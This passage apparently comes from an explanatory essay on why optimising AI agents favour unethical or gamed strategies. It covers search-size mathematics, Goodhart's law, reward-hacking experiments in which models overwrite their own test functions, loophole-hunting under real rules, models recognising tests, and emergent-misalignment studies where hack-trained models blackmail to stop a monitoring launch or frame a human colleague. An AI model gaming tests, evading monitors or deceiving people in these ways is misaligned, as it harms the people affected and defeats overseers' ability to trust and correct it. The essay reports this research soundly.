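Rearranging gives A = (T − Q) + C. The theorem assumes that T − Q has the same distribution for ethical and unethical strategies, so any difference in apparent return between the two groups comes from C. Suppose two plans for the shop would each earn the owner $5,000 after any fines, but one involves refusing valid refunds and will lead to $500 in fines. The AI leaves out the fines, so it values that plan at $5,500.

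The missing cost makes unethical plans look better on average, by an amount called Δ. It also makes their apparent returns vary more, because some plans would attract large fines and others small ones. The standard deviation of these returns is 1 + γ times that of ethical plans. This extra variation requires that high penalties don't coincide too closely with low returns in other respects, since the two would then partly cancel out.

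### From a share of the plans to the odds

If a fraction η of the available strategies is unethical, a random choice is unethical with probability η. The AI's choice is unethical with probability p. The paper compares the two using the unethical odds ratio:

Υ = [p / (1 − p)] / [η / (1 − η)]

When Υ is 1, the AI is no more likely than a random draw to choose an unethical strategy. Suppose η is 0.05 and Υ is 10. The odds of a random choice being unethical are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 0.53, which is a probability p of 0.53/1.53, or about 0.35. With η at 0.01 and the same Υ, p is about 0.09.

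### From a hundred plans to a million

Υ often grows with the number of plans. The figures below use the paper's model but are not from the paper. Suppose 1% of the shop's possible plans are unethical, and the apparent returns of ethical plans follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1,000. Let Δ be 0.5 and γ be 0.2, so unethical plans look $500 better on average and have a standard deviation of $1,200. The table gives the expected return of the best plan of each kind, in thousands of dollars above the average ethical plan.

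| Plans compared | Best ethical plan | Best unethical plan | Chance that the top plan is unethical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.51 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 4.39 | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.12 | 73% |

A random choice would be unethical 1% of the time in every row. With 10,000 plans, the best ethical plan is still ahead of the best unethical one on average, but the AI picks an unethical plan more than a quarter of the time. With a million plans, the best unethical plan is ahead on average.

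The best of n draws from a normal distribution grows very slowly with n, roughly like √(2 ln n). Among a million plans, 990,000 are ethical and 10,000 are unethical, but this gap in numbers matters less and less as both groups grow. The wider spread of the unethical plans multiplies their best draw by 1.2 at every size, so its effect does not shrink. If returns are normal and either Δ or γ is positive, p tends to 1 as the number of plans grows.

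Beale and colleagues also ran simulations with 10,000 strategies, a tenth of them unethical. When returns were normally distributed and unethical strategies had no advantage, an unethical strategy came top 10% of the time. That rose to 41% when Δ was 0.5, to 54% when γ was 0.2, and to 87% with both.

Normal distributions are convenient for this kind of calculation, but returns may not follow them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers some support for assuming normality, though in a different setting. When a language model's answers were optimised against a scoring model trained on comparisons between answers, the gains closely fitted a formula derived from choosing among independent normal draws with limited information about which is best. But chat answers differ from business plans, and a good fit to the average gain doesn't establish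 the shape of the extremes, which is what matters here.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result about much worse outcomes. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. The danger under these conditions comes from the AI's competence, and limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. The table above shows a milder version of this pattern, since the agent that compares only 100 plans rarely chooses an unethical one.

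### Why fat tails limit the odds

Fat-tailed returns behave differently. In the standard example, the Pareto distribution, the chance that a return exceeds x is x^(−ν), and a smaller ν means a fatter tail. If unethical returns are 1 + γ times as spread out, their chance of exceeding x is

(x / (1 + γ))^(−ν) = (1 + γ)^ν × x^(−ν)

So an unethical plan is (1 + γ)^ν times as likely as an ethical one to return more than x, however large x is. A wider search reaches further into the tail, but the ratio stays the same. Δ doesn't affect the ratio because a fixed $500 is negligible compared with extreme returns.

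When the distributions are normal, the ratio keeps growing as the threshold rises. With γ at 0.2 and Δ at zero, an unethical plan is about twice as likely as an ethical one to beat the average by two standard deviations (measured across ethical plans), about 14 times as likely to beat it by four, and about 290 times as likely to beat it by six.

In the fat-tailed case, Υ therefore tends to (1 + γ)^ν. For ν = 7, Beale and colleagues give a limit of about 1.4 when γ is 0.05 and about 17 when γ is 0.5. The shop's γ of 0.2 would give a limit of about 3.6. If 1% of plans were unethical, p would then level off at about 3.5% as the agent compared more plans.

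Their simulations followed the same pattern. With both advantages present, an unethical strategy came top 87% of the time for normal returns, 50% for moderately fat tails (a Student t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom) and 21% for very fat ones (4 degrees of freedom). The formula gives a limit of about 19% for the last case, so more searching would hardly change it. (The paper prints this limit as 0.15, which seems to be a slip.)

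Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study best-of-N selection, a search method developers use in practice. A model writes N answers to a question, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The score is the answer's true quality plus an error. If the errors are normal and unrelated to quality, the chosen answers keep getting better as N grows. If the errors have very fat tails, a very high score eventually stops being evidence of quality, and the chosen answers are on average no better than random ones.

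This is compatible with Beale and colleagues' finding that normal returns are the dangerous case, because the errors differ. The hidden penalty in their case is related to quality, since it affects only unethical plans and makes their scores more variable. Gui and colleagues also cover a similar case, in which errors vary most among the worst answers. Even normal errors can then make a wide search do worse than a random choice. In their simulations, this happened even though the scores still ranked answers fairly well overall.

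Failures of this kind were much rarer in real use. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and learned scoring model, with 32 answers to each question. A few combinations, all in code generation, did worse as the search widened. The failures were wrong answers rather than misconduct, and 32 answers is a tiny search compared with a million plans. But the results count against assuming that any flaw in a score will soon dominate the choice.

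### Plans that resemble each other

The theorem treats returns as independent draws. In the shop, a plan that quotes an invented price of $0.70 earns nearly the same as one that quotes $0.71, so a million plans give far fewer than a million separate chances of an extreme result. Beale and colleagues illustrate this by joining 1,001 independent normal values with straight lines and reading the curve every tenth of a unit, which gives about 10,000 readings. They conclude that only readings about two units apart can count as independent at the extremes, which leaves around 500.

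If the shop's million plans amounted to 10,000 independent ones, with the same 1% share of unethical plans, the chance of an unethical choice would be 27% instead of 73%. Similarity between plans therefore slows the effect but doesn't remove it.

In an aside, Beale and colleagues say that presumably someone could tweak any ethical strategy slightly to make it more profitable but unethical. Suppose an agent finds the best honest plan, but would make $550 more over the year by also refusing 300 refunds. If every honest plan has a more profitable dishonest variant like this, and the search includes the variants, then the most profitable plan is never honest, whatever the size of the search or the distribution of returns. This is a strong assumption, though, because even the best honest plan must have a more profitable dishonest variant, and a business that depends on its reputation might lose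 more from dishonesty than it gained.

Similar plans also make η hard to define. If an agent considers 30 slightly different false quotes, they could be counted as 30 unethical plans or as one. Thorstad's objection to counting end states applies here too. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit to its model. The model shows that catastrophic outcomes are possible under a wide class of alignment tests, but calculating their probability would require assuming a distribution for the values that the AI ends up with.

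### An AI that can estimate the fine

Imperial College London's *New mathematical principle used to prevent AI from making unethical decisions* explains the theorem by saying the AI has no moral sense and so "cannot distinguish between ethical and unethical strategies". This describes a simple pricing program well, but a language model that has read about consumer law can tell that refusing valid refunds is wrong and may lead to a fine.

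Such an AI could subtract its own estimate of the penalty from each plan's return. Suppose three dishonest plans will each cost $500 in fines, and the AI estimates $300, $500 and $700. Its estimates are right on average, so Δ disappears. But the first plan looks $200 better than it is, so a search for the highest return will tend to find it. The errors make the estimated returns of unethical plans vary more than those of ethical ones, so γ stays above zero, and if returns are normally distributed, a large enough search still ends in an unethical choice.

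This is a form of the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits to Smith and Winkler in 2006. The option that looks best on limited data tends to look better than it is, because its good score is partly luck. An agent that understood this would treat an unusually profitable plan as a sign that it had underestimated the penalty, and would lower its estimate of the plan's value. If it did this well enough, it would remove the remaining advantage. So the theorem doesn't require complete ignorance of the penalty, but it loses its force for an AI that estimates penalties accurately and allows for its own errors.

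An objective can give some weight to avoiding a harm and still favor a plan that causes it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* gives an example in which the objective rises with both the number of meals prepared and the satisfaction of the customers. The best feasible plan under this objective sacrifices satisfaction completely because doing so allows so many more meals.

### If honest plans earn more

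The assumption of equal true returns means that, apart from other forecasting errors, fraud and honesty earn the same after penalties are paid. Fraud must therefore bring in more before penalties. A shopkeeper might object that honest plans earn more even without fines, because customers come back.

Suppose honest plans truly earn $1,000 more on average, while the hidden penalties still average $500. Δ is then −0.5, so honest plans also look better on average. If γ stays at 0.2, the best honest plan in a search of a million has an expected score of 4.86, and the best dishonest one 4.12. The expected scores become equal only at around 100 billion plans, compared with about 100,000 in the original example. An advantage for honesty can therefore postpone the reversal beyond any search a real agent would make, even though the theorem's limit is unchanged.

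The same arithmetic applies if training gives the AI a motive to avoid dishonesty. If the agent treats dishonesty as a fixed $1,000 loss, Δ again falls from 0.5 to −0.5. A large enough search could in principle find a fraud profitable enough to outweigh this loss. An agent that rejects dishonest plans however profitable they are would not choose that fraud, provided that it recognised the plan as dishonest.

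The limit changes if the returns of honest plans also vary more than those of unethical ones. With normal returns, a wider search is then more likely to end in an honest plan. With fat-tailed returns, Beale and colleagues show that if one group has a fatter tail, the probability that the best plan comes from that group tends to 1. In a shop, good trading may well have the longer tail, given how far the agents' balances fall short of Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy. The theorem applies poorly to a shop where one new product can multiply sales, unless the agent sells the product and cheats the customers as well.

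### Wrongs that nobody punishes

Defining "unethical" by later penalties makes the theorem precise, but it leads to odd results. If nobody ever finds out about the refused refunds, C is zero and the refusals count as ethical. A boycott over a fair policy would make that policy unethical. If no wrongdoing were ever punished, no strategy would be unethical in the paper's sense, and the theorem would not apply to fraud.

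The mathematics can do without the penalties, however. In the first section, S(m) was the balance a plan produces and W(m) the wrong it does, in dollars. The balance can be written as

S(m) = [S(m) − W(m)] + W(m)

This has the same form as A = (T − Q) + C, with the harm to other people in place of the penalty. Suppose honest and dishonest plans are equally good on the whole once the harm is counted. The average balance of dishonest plans is then higher by the average harm, and their balances vary more if the amount of harm varies. The results about search size follow as before.

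The assumption is harder to check in this version, because checking it means putting a price on being deceived. In practice, when wrongdoing leads to fines, the owner loses money and has a reason to correct the AI's calculation. Banks have paid more than $276 billion in penalties for misconduct, according to the paper. But if nobody punishes the fraud, even an AI that forecast the true return perfectly would choose it, and the owner would profit.

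### Accurate records of incomplete returns

An AI has to estimate apparent returns from data such as the shop's past accounts. Better accounts reduce Q, the ordinary forecasting error, but they don't affect C. For example, the accounts could correctly show that refusing refunds raised the balance by $550 and still leave out the cost. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it.

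More data helps when it carries information about what people want. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scoring model and K measures how far optimisation moves the AI from its starting behaviour. If K grows faster than log M, the AI risks exploiting errors in the scoring model, so a larger M justifies more optimisation. But in their experiments a large model made each comparison, and its judgement counted as the true preference. A billion entries in the shop's accounts would contain no such judgement about the refunds, so they would only make the AI more confident about which plans raise the balance.

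Cleaning the records can make this worse. If developers delete every unethical plan, C is zero for every plan that remains. The AI can still work out what a false quote would earn, but it has no examples from which to learn the penalties for fraud. Records of frauds and the resulting fines would provide them. So would legal texts and newspaper reports, but the strict definition of clean text excludes those that describe the misconduct. A model trained on strictly clean data is therefore closer to the theorem's ignorant optimiser than a model trained on text about fraud and its punishment.

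Someone then has to supply the missing cost from outside the data. Beale and colleagues recommend adjusting the objective where possible, or making the search explicitly reject unethical outcomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* suggests moving away from maximisation, for instance by building AIs that choose at random among good options. Where the objective can't be fixed, Beale and colleagues advise ranking a large sample of strategies by apparent return and inspecting those at the top. In their simulation with normal returns and both advantages, 10% of all strategies were unethical, but about 39% of the top 200 were. A statistical test on those 200 detected the difference between ethical and unethical strategies in 90% of the samples. When returns had the fattest tails, the test detected it in only about 5%, which is no better than chance.

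## Proxy goals and specification gaming

A harm missing from an objective is hard to add when nobody can measure it. The shop's owner may care whether customers are treated fairly and whether wholesalers will still trust the shop next year, but she can't measure trust as easily as she can check the bank balance. So she uses the balance as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what she wants. Developers do the same in training when they use passing tests as a proxy for working code and high ratings as a proxy for helpful answers.

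Specification gaming means satisfying an objective as written while defeating its purpose. Reward hacking is the kind aimed at a training reward, a test or another automatic check. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* defines a hack as a response that earns the reward while a loophole is open but fails once the researchers close it, which a program can check.

In the best-known example of specification gaming, from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a spot where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there instead of finishing the race. This defeated the purpose of the game but wronged nobody. An AI can also game its objective by unethical means, or use unethical means without gaming it.

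| | Ethical means | Unethical means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defeats the objective's purpose | The boat circles for points | A shop agent told to raise customer ratings writes the ratings itself |
| Serves the objective's purpose | A shop agent told to make money stocks cold drinks in July | A shop agent invents quotes for an owner who wants nothing but money |

The owner who wants only money has specified her goal perfectly, but her objective still leaves out the harm to the wholesaler because she doesn't care about it. This omission is enough to satisfy the third premise, that some unethical means score best. Better measurement would help an owner who wanted a fair agent, but it wouldn't protect a wholesaler from an owner with no interest in fairness. Experiments on gaming therefore cover only part of the premise. They show how a well-intended objective can come to favour acts that the people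 who set it would reject, and only some of those acts are dishonest.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, which came up in the last section, takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms of it. Suppose the owner uses customer ratings as a proxy for customer satisfaction:

- Regressional: as with the optimizer's curse, the product with the highest rating probably owes some of it to luck.
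- Extremal: ratings may track satisfaction over the usual range but not at the very top, where a perfect average might mean three customers who are all the owner's cousins.
- Causal: satisfaction leads to high ratings, but raising the ratings in some other way, such as a discount for five stars, doesn't make anyone more satisfied.
- Adversarial: a supplier who knows that the owner relies on ratings buys fake ones for his own products.

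Luck or unusual samples can make a measure misleading even when no one behaves badly. A measure can also fail because an agent raises it without advancing the goal it stands for. This leads to misconduct when the easiest way to raise the measure is dishonest, as it is for an agent that can write the ratings itself.

### What the score leaves out

An agent can also damage something by neglecting it. Suppose the shop agent can spend up to 100 units of effort a week on trading and customer care, and the shop's true value to the owner is the product of the two amounts. The agent starts with 30 units on each and leaves 40 unused. Its score counts only trading.

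| Trading (counted) | Customer care (not counted) | True worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30 | 900 |
| 70 | 30 | 2,100 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Using the idle effort more than doubles the shop's worth. After that, each extra unit of trading takes a unit away from customer care. At 90 units of trading and 10 of customer care, the owner is no better off than at the start, but the agent continues because its score is still rising.

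Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person values several attributes, and the AI's objective includes only some of them. If all the attributes draw on shared resources and the AI keeps optimising, it drives the omitted ones to their minimum. Under further conditions on how much those attributes matter as they run out, there is no limit to how badly off the person can end up. The person does better if they can revise the objective as the AI works, which in the shop would mean adding customer care to the score at 70 and 30.

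The result depends on the attributes competing with each other. If well-treated customers spend more, the agent will treat them well, but only as far as doing so raises its balance. Honesty towards the wholesaler does compete with the balance, since it cost $200 per order in the earlier haggling example. An agent optimising the balance therefore has a reason to lie more, until the risk of getting caught makes further lies unprofitable.

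### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

Objectives can also go wrong by including too much. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If health is her reason, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but an assistant that mistook her means for her end would serve more vegetables.

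They show how badly this mistake can turn out with a three-state example that fits the shop well. On most days the agent earns nothing while it waits for a new wholesaler to show interest. Each day, one agrees to a meeting with probability ε. A day of meetings costs $1. The agent can then either sign a deal worth M dollars and go back to waiting, or prolong the meeting for another day.

Let ε be 0.01 and M be 1,000. A full round takes 102 days on average, made up of 100 days of waiting, one of meeting and one of signing. It earns $999, or about $9.79 a day. Prolonging a meeting forever loses $1 a day, and no other policy does worse.

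Now suppose the developers reward each day of meetings with 50 points instead of deducting points for it, because meetings lead to deals. Completing the round earns 1,050 points in 102 days, or about 10.3 a day, while staying in the meeting earns 50 a day, so an agent that maximises this reward never signs a deal. Any bonus above about 9.9 points a day, or 1% of the value of a deal, has the same effect.

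A developer could learn the reward from the owner's choices instead of handing out bonuses, but people choose partly by what they expect to happen next. The owner sensibly prefers a day that ends in a meeting to one that ends in more waiting. Standard reward learning assumes that she chose the meeting for what it was worth in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when the data compare single steps from the same starting point and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward for each state equals its long-run value plus a constant, even with unlimited data. With the shop's numbers, the learned rewards relative to a day of waiting would be about 990 for signing and about 979 for meeting. An agent trained on these rewards would stay in the meeting forever, even though the owner made no mistakes.

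The example is so sensitive because the agent can't return often to the high-reward state and can stay as long as it likes in a state that people value only for what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in more complex environments with these two features, but their theorem about small errors covers only this example, and they think their definition of the error is probably too strict for real systems. The agent in the example is useless but not dishonest, though it would become dishonest if it had to give the wholesaler false hope to keep him in the room.

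### Perfect labels and small scorers

Imperfect proxies are often useful up to a point. A toy example in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows the usual pattern. Each candidate answer has a proxy score x between 0 and 1, and its true quality is proportional to x¹²(1 − x). Quality therefore rises with the proxy score until x is about 0.92, then drops to zero. If a program draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the average true quality, on a scale where the best possible answer gets 1, is

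n / [0.0294 × (n + 12)(n + 13)]

This gives 0.19 for a single answer, 0.68 for 12, 0.27 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. The proxy score rises throughout.

The toy proxy is wrong by design, but in the experiment described in the first section, some proxies showed the same rise and fall after learning from perfect labels. The labels came from AlpacaRM, a scoring model trained on human preferences. The researchers trained small proxy scorers on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 labelled pairs of answers, with either no label noise or 25%, and repeated each run with four random seeds. They then used the proxies to choose among up to 12,600 answers per prompt.

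The pattern was clearer with less data, but more data didn't necessarily solve the problem. The researchers suggest that a proxy trained on few examples makes errors that vary sharply from answer to answer, so a small search can produce a misleading early gain. With more data, the errors may appear immediately, so true quality falls from the start. In some runs, the proxy conflicted with true quality throughout, and picking an answer at random would have been best. In others, true quality fell or stalled, then recovered when the search became very wide.

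The scorers' small size may have been part of the problem. They had 44 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a thirtieth as many as the model that wrote the answers, and a larger scorer might have made better use of the same labels. The failures were also bad answers rather than lies. A separate problem is that a model can learn the wrong goal even from correct labels.

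### Cheating by trial and error

Developers can read a set of examples before training a model to imitate them, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own examples during training. A developer who starts with clean problems can therefore end up training the model on thousands of solutions that cheat.

*Steering RL Training* follows this process from the beginning in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model received 992 programming puzzles with the loophole described earlier under *SimHack*, which lets it replace the function that tests its solution. The prompt never mentioned this option. Passing the tests earned a reward of 3, and correct formatting earned 0.5.

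Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Each training step used 256 answers, so this would happen about once every four steps. The training method compares each answer with 15 others to the same puzzle. If 15 answers fail and earn 0.5 each, while one overwrites the tests and earns 3.5, the group's average is 0.69. The overwriting answer is 2.81 above that average, so training makes it more likely. An honest solution would have received the same boost, but only about 20% of the model's honest attempts at these puzzles succeeded at first, while a test function that approves everything works on every puzzle.

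Within about 80 to 100 steps, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run. The researchers then tested the models on new puzzles and changed the name of the test function so a memorised name wouldn't help. The models hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases they solved the puzzle but overwrote the tests anyway. Some of the replacement test functions did nothing, while others contained incorrect tests written to match the model's wrong answer. Models trained on the same puzzles without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

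The model may have misunderstood what the function was for. The researchers tried a more detailed prompt to rule this out. In a single run with that prompt, the model still learned to hack, but only about 21% of the time. Confusion may therefore explain some of the 79%, though one run isn't enough to tell how much.

The speed at which hacking takes over varies considerably. *SimHack* measures when at least half of a model's answers become hacks, across 325 training runs with puzzles of this kind. A model that hacks more before training doesn't always reach that point sooner. Presenting easy puzzles before hard ones made hacking worse, and allowing more attempts per puzzle made it take over faster. Even five complete runs predicted only roughly what the same training recipe would do again, as their median differed from that of five further runs by about 24%. Someone who repeats such an experiment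 and sees little hacking may have stopped too early.

Catching the cheats helped, though not always in proportion to how many the monitor caught. With a perfect monitor, subtracting 3 points for each hack kept hacking at about 0%. Throwing the hacks out of the training data instead left 0.9%, apparently because answers that were correct but also overwrote the tests stayed in and grew more common. When the researchers made the monitor wrong 10% of the time, the penalty failed in one run of three. In that run, 90% of hacks lost their 3 points and earned 0.5, while the other 10% slipped through and earned 3.5. The average was

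0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that failed earned only 0.5, so hacking still earned more. A penalty of 4 would lower the average reward for hacking to −0.1, but it would also punish innocent answers more harshly when the monitor flagged them by mistake. Yet when the researchers based penalties on a monitor that read the model's internal activity, they prevented hacking completely, even though the monitor was only 80% accurate during training. It may have detected something that comes before a hack, but the researchers hadn't established what.

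None of this involved clean text. Qwen's pretraining almost certainly included code with faked tests and people complaining about it, so the experiment can't show that a model would invent the trick without having seen it. It shows that training can turn a behavior that appears in about one in a thousand answers into the normal one, without a developer supplying any examples. Closing the loophole was enough to prevent this kind of cheating, which is somewhat encouraging for developers who try to provide sound tasks, though loopholes are easier to close in a few hundred puzzles than in a task like running a shop.

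### Loopholes in real rules

Laws and contracts also state their purposes imperfectly. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings to test whether reinforcement learning would lead a model to exploit loopholes in rules. For 32 settings, they took real rules and removed the amendments that later closed known loopholes. They invented another 20 with planted loopholes, and made the final 20 by rewriting those as stories about imaginary worlds.

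In each setting, the model reads the rules and the scoring criteria, then writes a plan. A second model translates the plan into actions from a fixed list and works out the score. No one asks the model to find loopholes, but when a plan exploits one, the program adds a rule against it to the prompt and training continues.

One setting rewards a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The trained model's plan recommended "hidden city" tickets, where the traveller buys a cheaper ticket to somewhere further on and gets off at the connection. It also recommended carrying only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final airport, and keeping frequent flyer accounts separate from such bookings. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments the researchers had removed.

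Across the 32 real settings, trained models found 61% of the loopholes that the removed amendments had closed. The untrained model found 54% when the researchers drew the same number of plans from it in a single pass. In the imaginary worlds, the untrained model did better, with 61% against 52%. Most of the ability existed before this training, and a wide search was enough to reveal it, much as the theorem about large searches would suggest. Training also added some general ability. Models trained only on the real settings found more loopholes in the imaginary worlds than models trained on those worlds directly, and the largest gap was over 15 percentage points.

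The experiment does not come close to testing a model trained on clean text, because the real loopholes had appeared in news reports, forums and policy documents that the model could have read. In a setting based on American drug patents, the model first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, then some that only pending bills address. Liu and colleagues treat this order as a sign that training can retrace the history of a regulation, but a model that had read about that history might well produce the same order.

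The set-up also encouraged loophole hunting more than the phrase "nobody asks for loopholes" suggests. Plans earned a bonus for beating the best score so far, and the model could tell from the growing list of new rules that earlier plans had gone too far. These features can't fully explain the results, since the first loophole plan found in each setting already matched 44% of the removed amendments on average.

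When the researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring by as much as 20, the models took longer to find their first loophole but still found most of them, presumably because a plan that follows the letter of a rule avoids the penalty. Refusals also did little to prevent this, because the models often refused when asked directly for loopholes but almost never when asked to earn points under the same rules. When asked to review the plans afterwards, the model flagged only 37% of them as exploitative.

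The 61% success rate in this experiment does not measure how many of the plans were unethical. Getting off a plane early breaks a contract with the airline, but many people would do it without feeling guilty. A drug company that pays a rival to delay a cheaper medicine makes patients pay more. The experiment counts both as successes. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measurement of real-world damage.

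### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

Overwriting a test is a minor offence, but it becomes more serious if a model that learns to do it also becomes more willing to deceive or harm people in other situations. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in 2025 in models that had learned to reward hack, and *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

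The researchers trained a model on 103 coding problems whose test cases were wrong, so an honest solution could not pass. The prompt contained hints about how to cheat, for example by exiting the program before any test ran. As a control, they trained other copies of the model in an environment with these weaknesses fixed. They then put the models in situations unrelated to coding. An automated auditor acted out 101 scenarios, and a judge scored the model on eight kinds of bad behaviour. In a separate scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop the launch of a system for monitoring it. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could invent a violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand its AI trading programme. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and averages the eight behaviour scores with the results of these two scenarios.

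Misconduct in these scenarios rose at about the time a model learned to hack, and models that never learned to hack showed no rise. The five hacking runs ended with misconduct scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Other models were trained with an extra line in the prompt saying that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". They also learned to hack, but their scores stayed close to those of models that hadn't.

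This is hard to explain if practice at cheating makes a model generally dishonest, because both groups had plenty of practice. The groups differed in what the prompt implied about the cheating. Jose and Stastny think pretraining presumably links reward hacking with bad behaviour in general, so a model that learns to hack without permission also picks up other bad behaviour associated with it.

To try to break this link before the hacking began, the researchers trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate. After learning to hack, however, it behaved worse than the models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, which did not overlap with the other models' scores (p = 0.008). The documents had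 already made it behave somewhat worse in the blackmail scenario before any hacking, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded that scenario.

The researchers found it easier to create a new link, between reward hacking and consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. They wrote about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers favor consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Learning to hack did not make the original model's answers more consequentialist, but it noticeably did so for a model that had first read the documents. So the text a model has read can affect what else it learns when it learns to hack.

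The study used one model and one coding environment, and its hints make it a poor test of whether models discover cheating unaided. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from prompts that permit hacking. But if their explanation is right, the spread of misconduct depends on associations in human writing, which fits the rival view that models copy misconduct from that writing. A model trained on clean text could still discover by chance how to overwrite its tests and learn to do it every time. But if it had read no stories connecting that trick to blackmail, it might never go on to frame a colleague unless doing so also raised its score.

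## How correct examples can still teach the wrong goal

Most of the failures in the last section began with a flaw in a score, a task or a set of rules. Suppose the developers of the shop agent remove all such flaws, so that every practice case has an honest solution and only honest solutions earn a reward. The agent may then finish training with a spotless record and still, according to the fourth premise, have no motive to reject a profitable lie in a case unlike the ones it practised on.

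### Two clerks with the same record

Before she had an AI, the shop's owner employed a clerk to decide refund claims. In his first year he decided 500 claims, all honestly, and he knew that she was auditing every one. He may be honest, or he may cheat when nobody is going to check. She can't tell which from the record, because either kind of man would have produced it.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. Bayes' rule shows why a longer record of the same kind doesn't help:

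odds after = odds before × P(record | honest) / P(record | afraid of audits)

Suppose the owner initially thought honesty was three times as likely as fear. An honest man and a fearful man would both be certain to behave well under audit, so the probability of good behavior is 1 in either case, and the odds are still 3 to 1 after 500 claims or 50,000.

The two men would act differently only on claims where cheating pays and they believe nobody will look. Suppose 10 of the 500 claims were like that, and a man who feared only audits had a one-in-two chance of cheating on each. The chance that he stayed honest on all ten is 1 in 1,024, so a clean record now raises the odds that the clerk is honest to about 3,000 to 1.

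The explanation may also be more mundane. If no claim that year exceeded $20, the clerk may pay any claim up to $20. If every customer was a regular, he may be honest only with regulars. The owner would have to think of each explanation before she could look for different cases to rule it out.

Developers also can't reward a case without checking it. A training case that tests whether an agent is acting from fear of audits therefore has to look unwatched to the agent while the developers are watching. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, point to extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial test environments from real use. Such a model could recognise the training case as a test.

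### The agent that ran past the coin

In goal misgeneralisation, a model behaves correctly in training but learns a different goal from the intended one, and the difference shows only in new situations. In the standard example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

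The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Every reward in training had been correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points in every level the agent had seen.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. *CoinRun* suggests that the difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. Letting the agent ask a supervisor for help improved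 its play, but when the decision to ask depended on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had gone wrong.

The CoinRun agent is therefore closer to the clerk who pays anything under $20. It is a poor model of the frightened clerk, who knows what the owner wants and behaves well to avoid getting caught.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, not just as a means of opening chests. The meetings example in the last section had a similar result, but there the developers' mistake was in the reward itself.

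### From a wrong goal to a lie

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes the feedback in such cases as underspecified rather than incorrect. Several goals are consistent with the feedback, and the model's built-in tendencies and chance determine which one it learns. The researchers found that this can also happen without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the model asked the user for the two unknown values and then answered. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" It had learned to ask the user something before answering.

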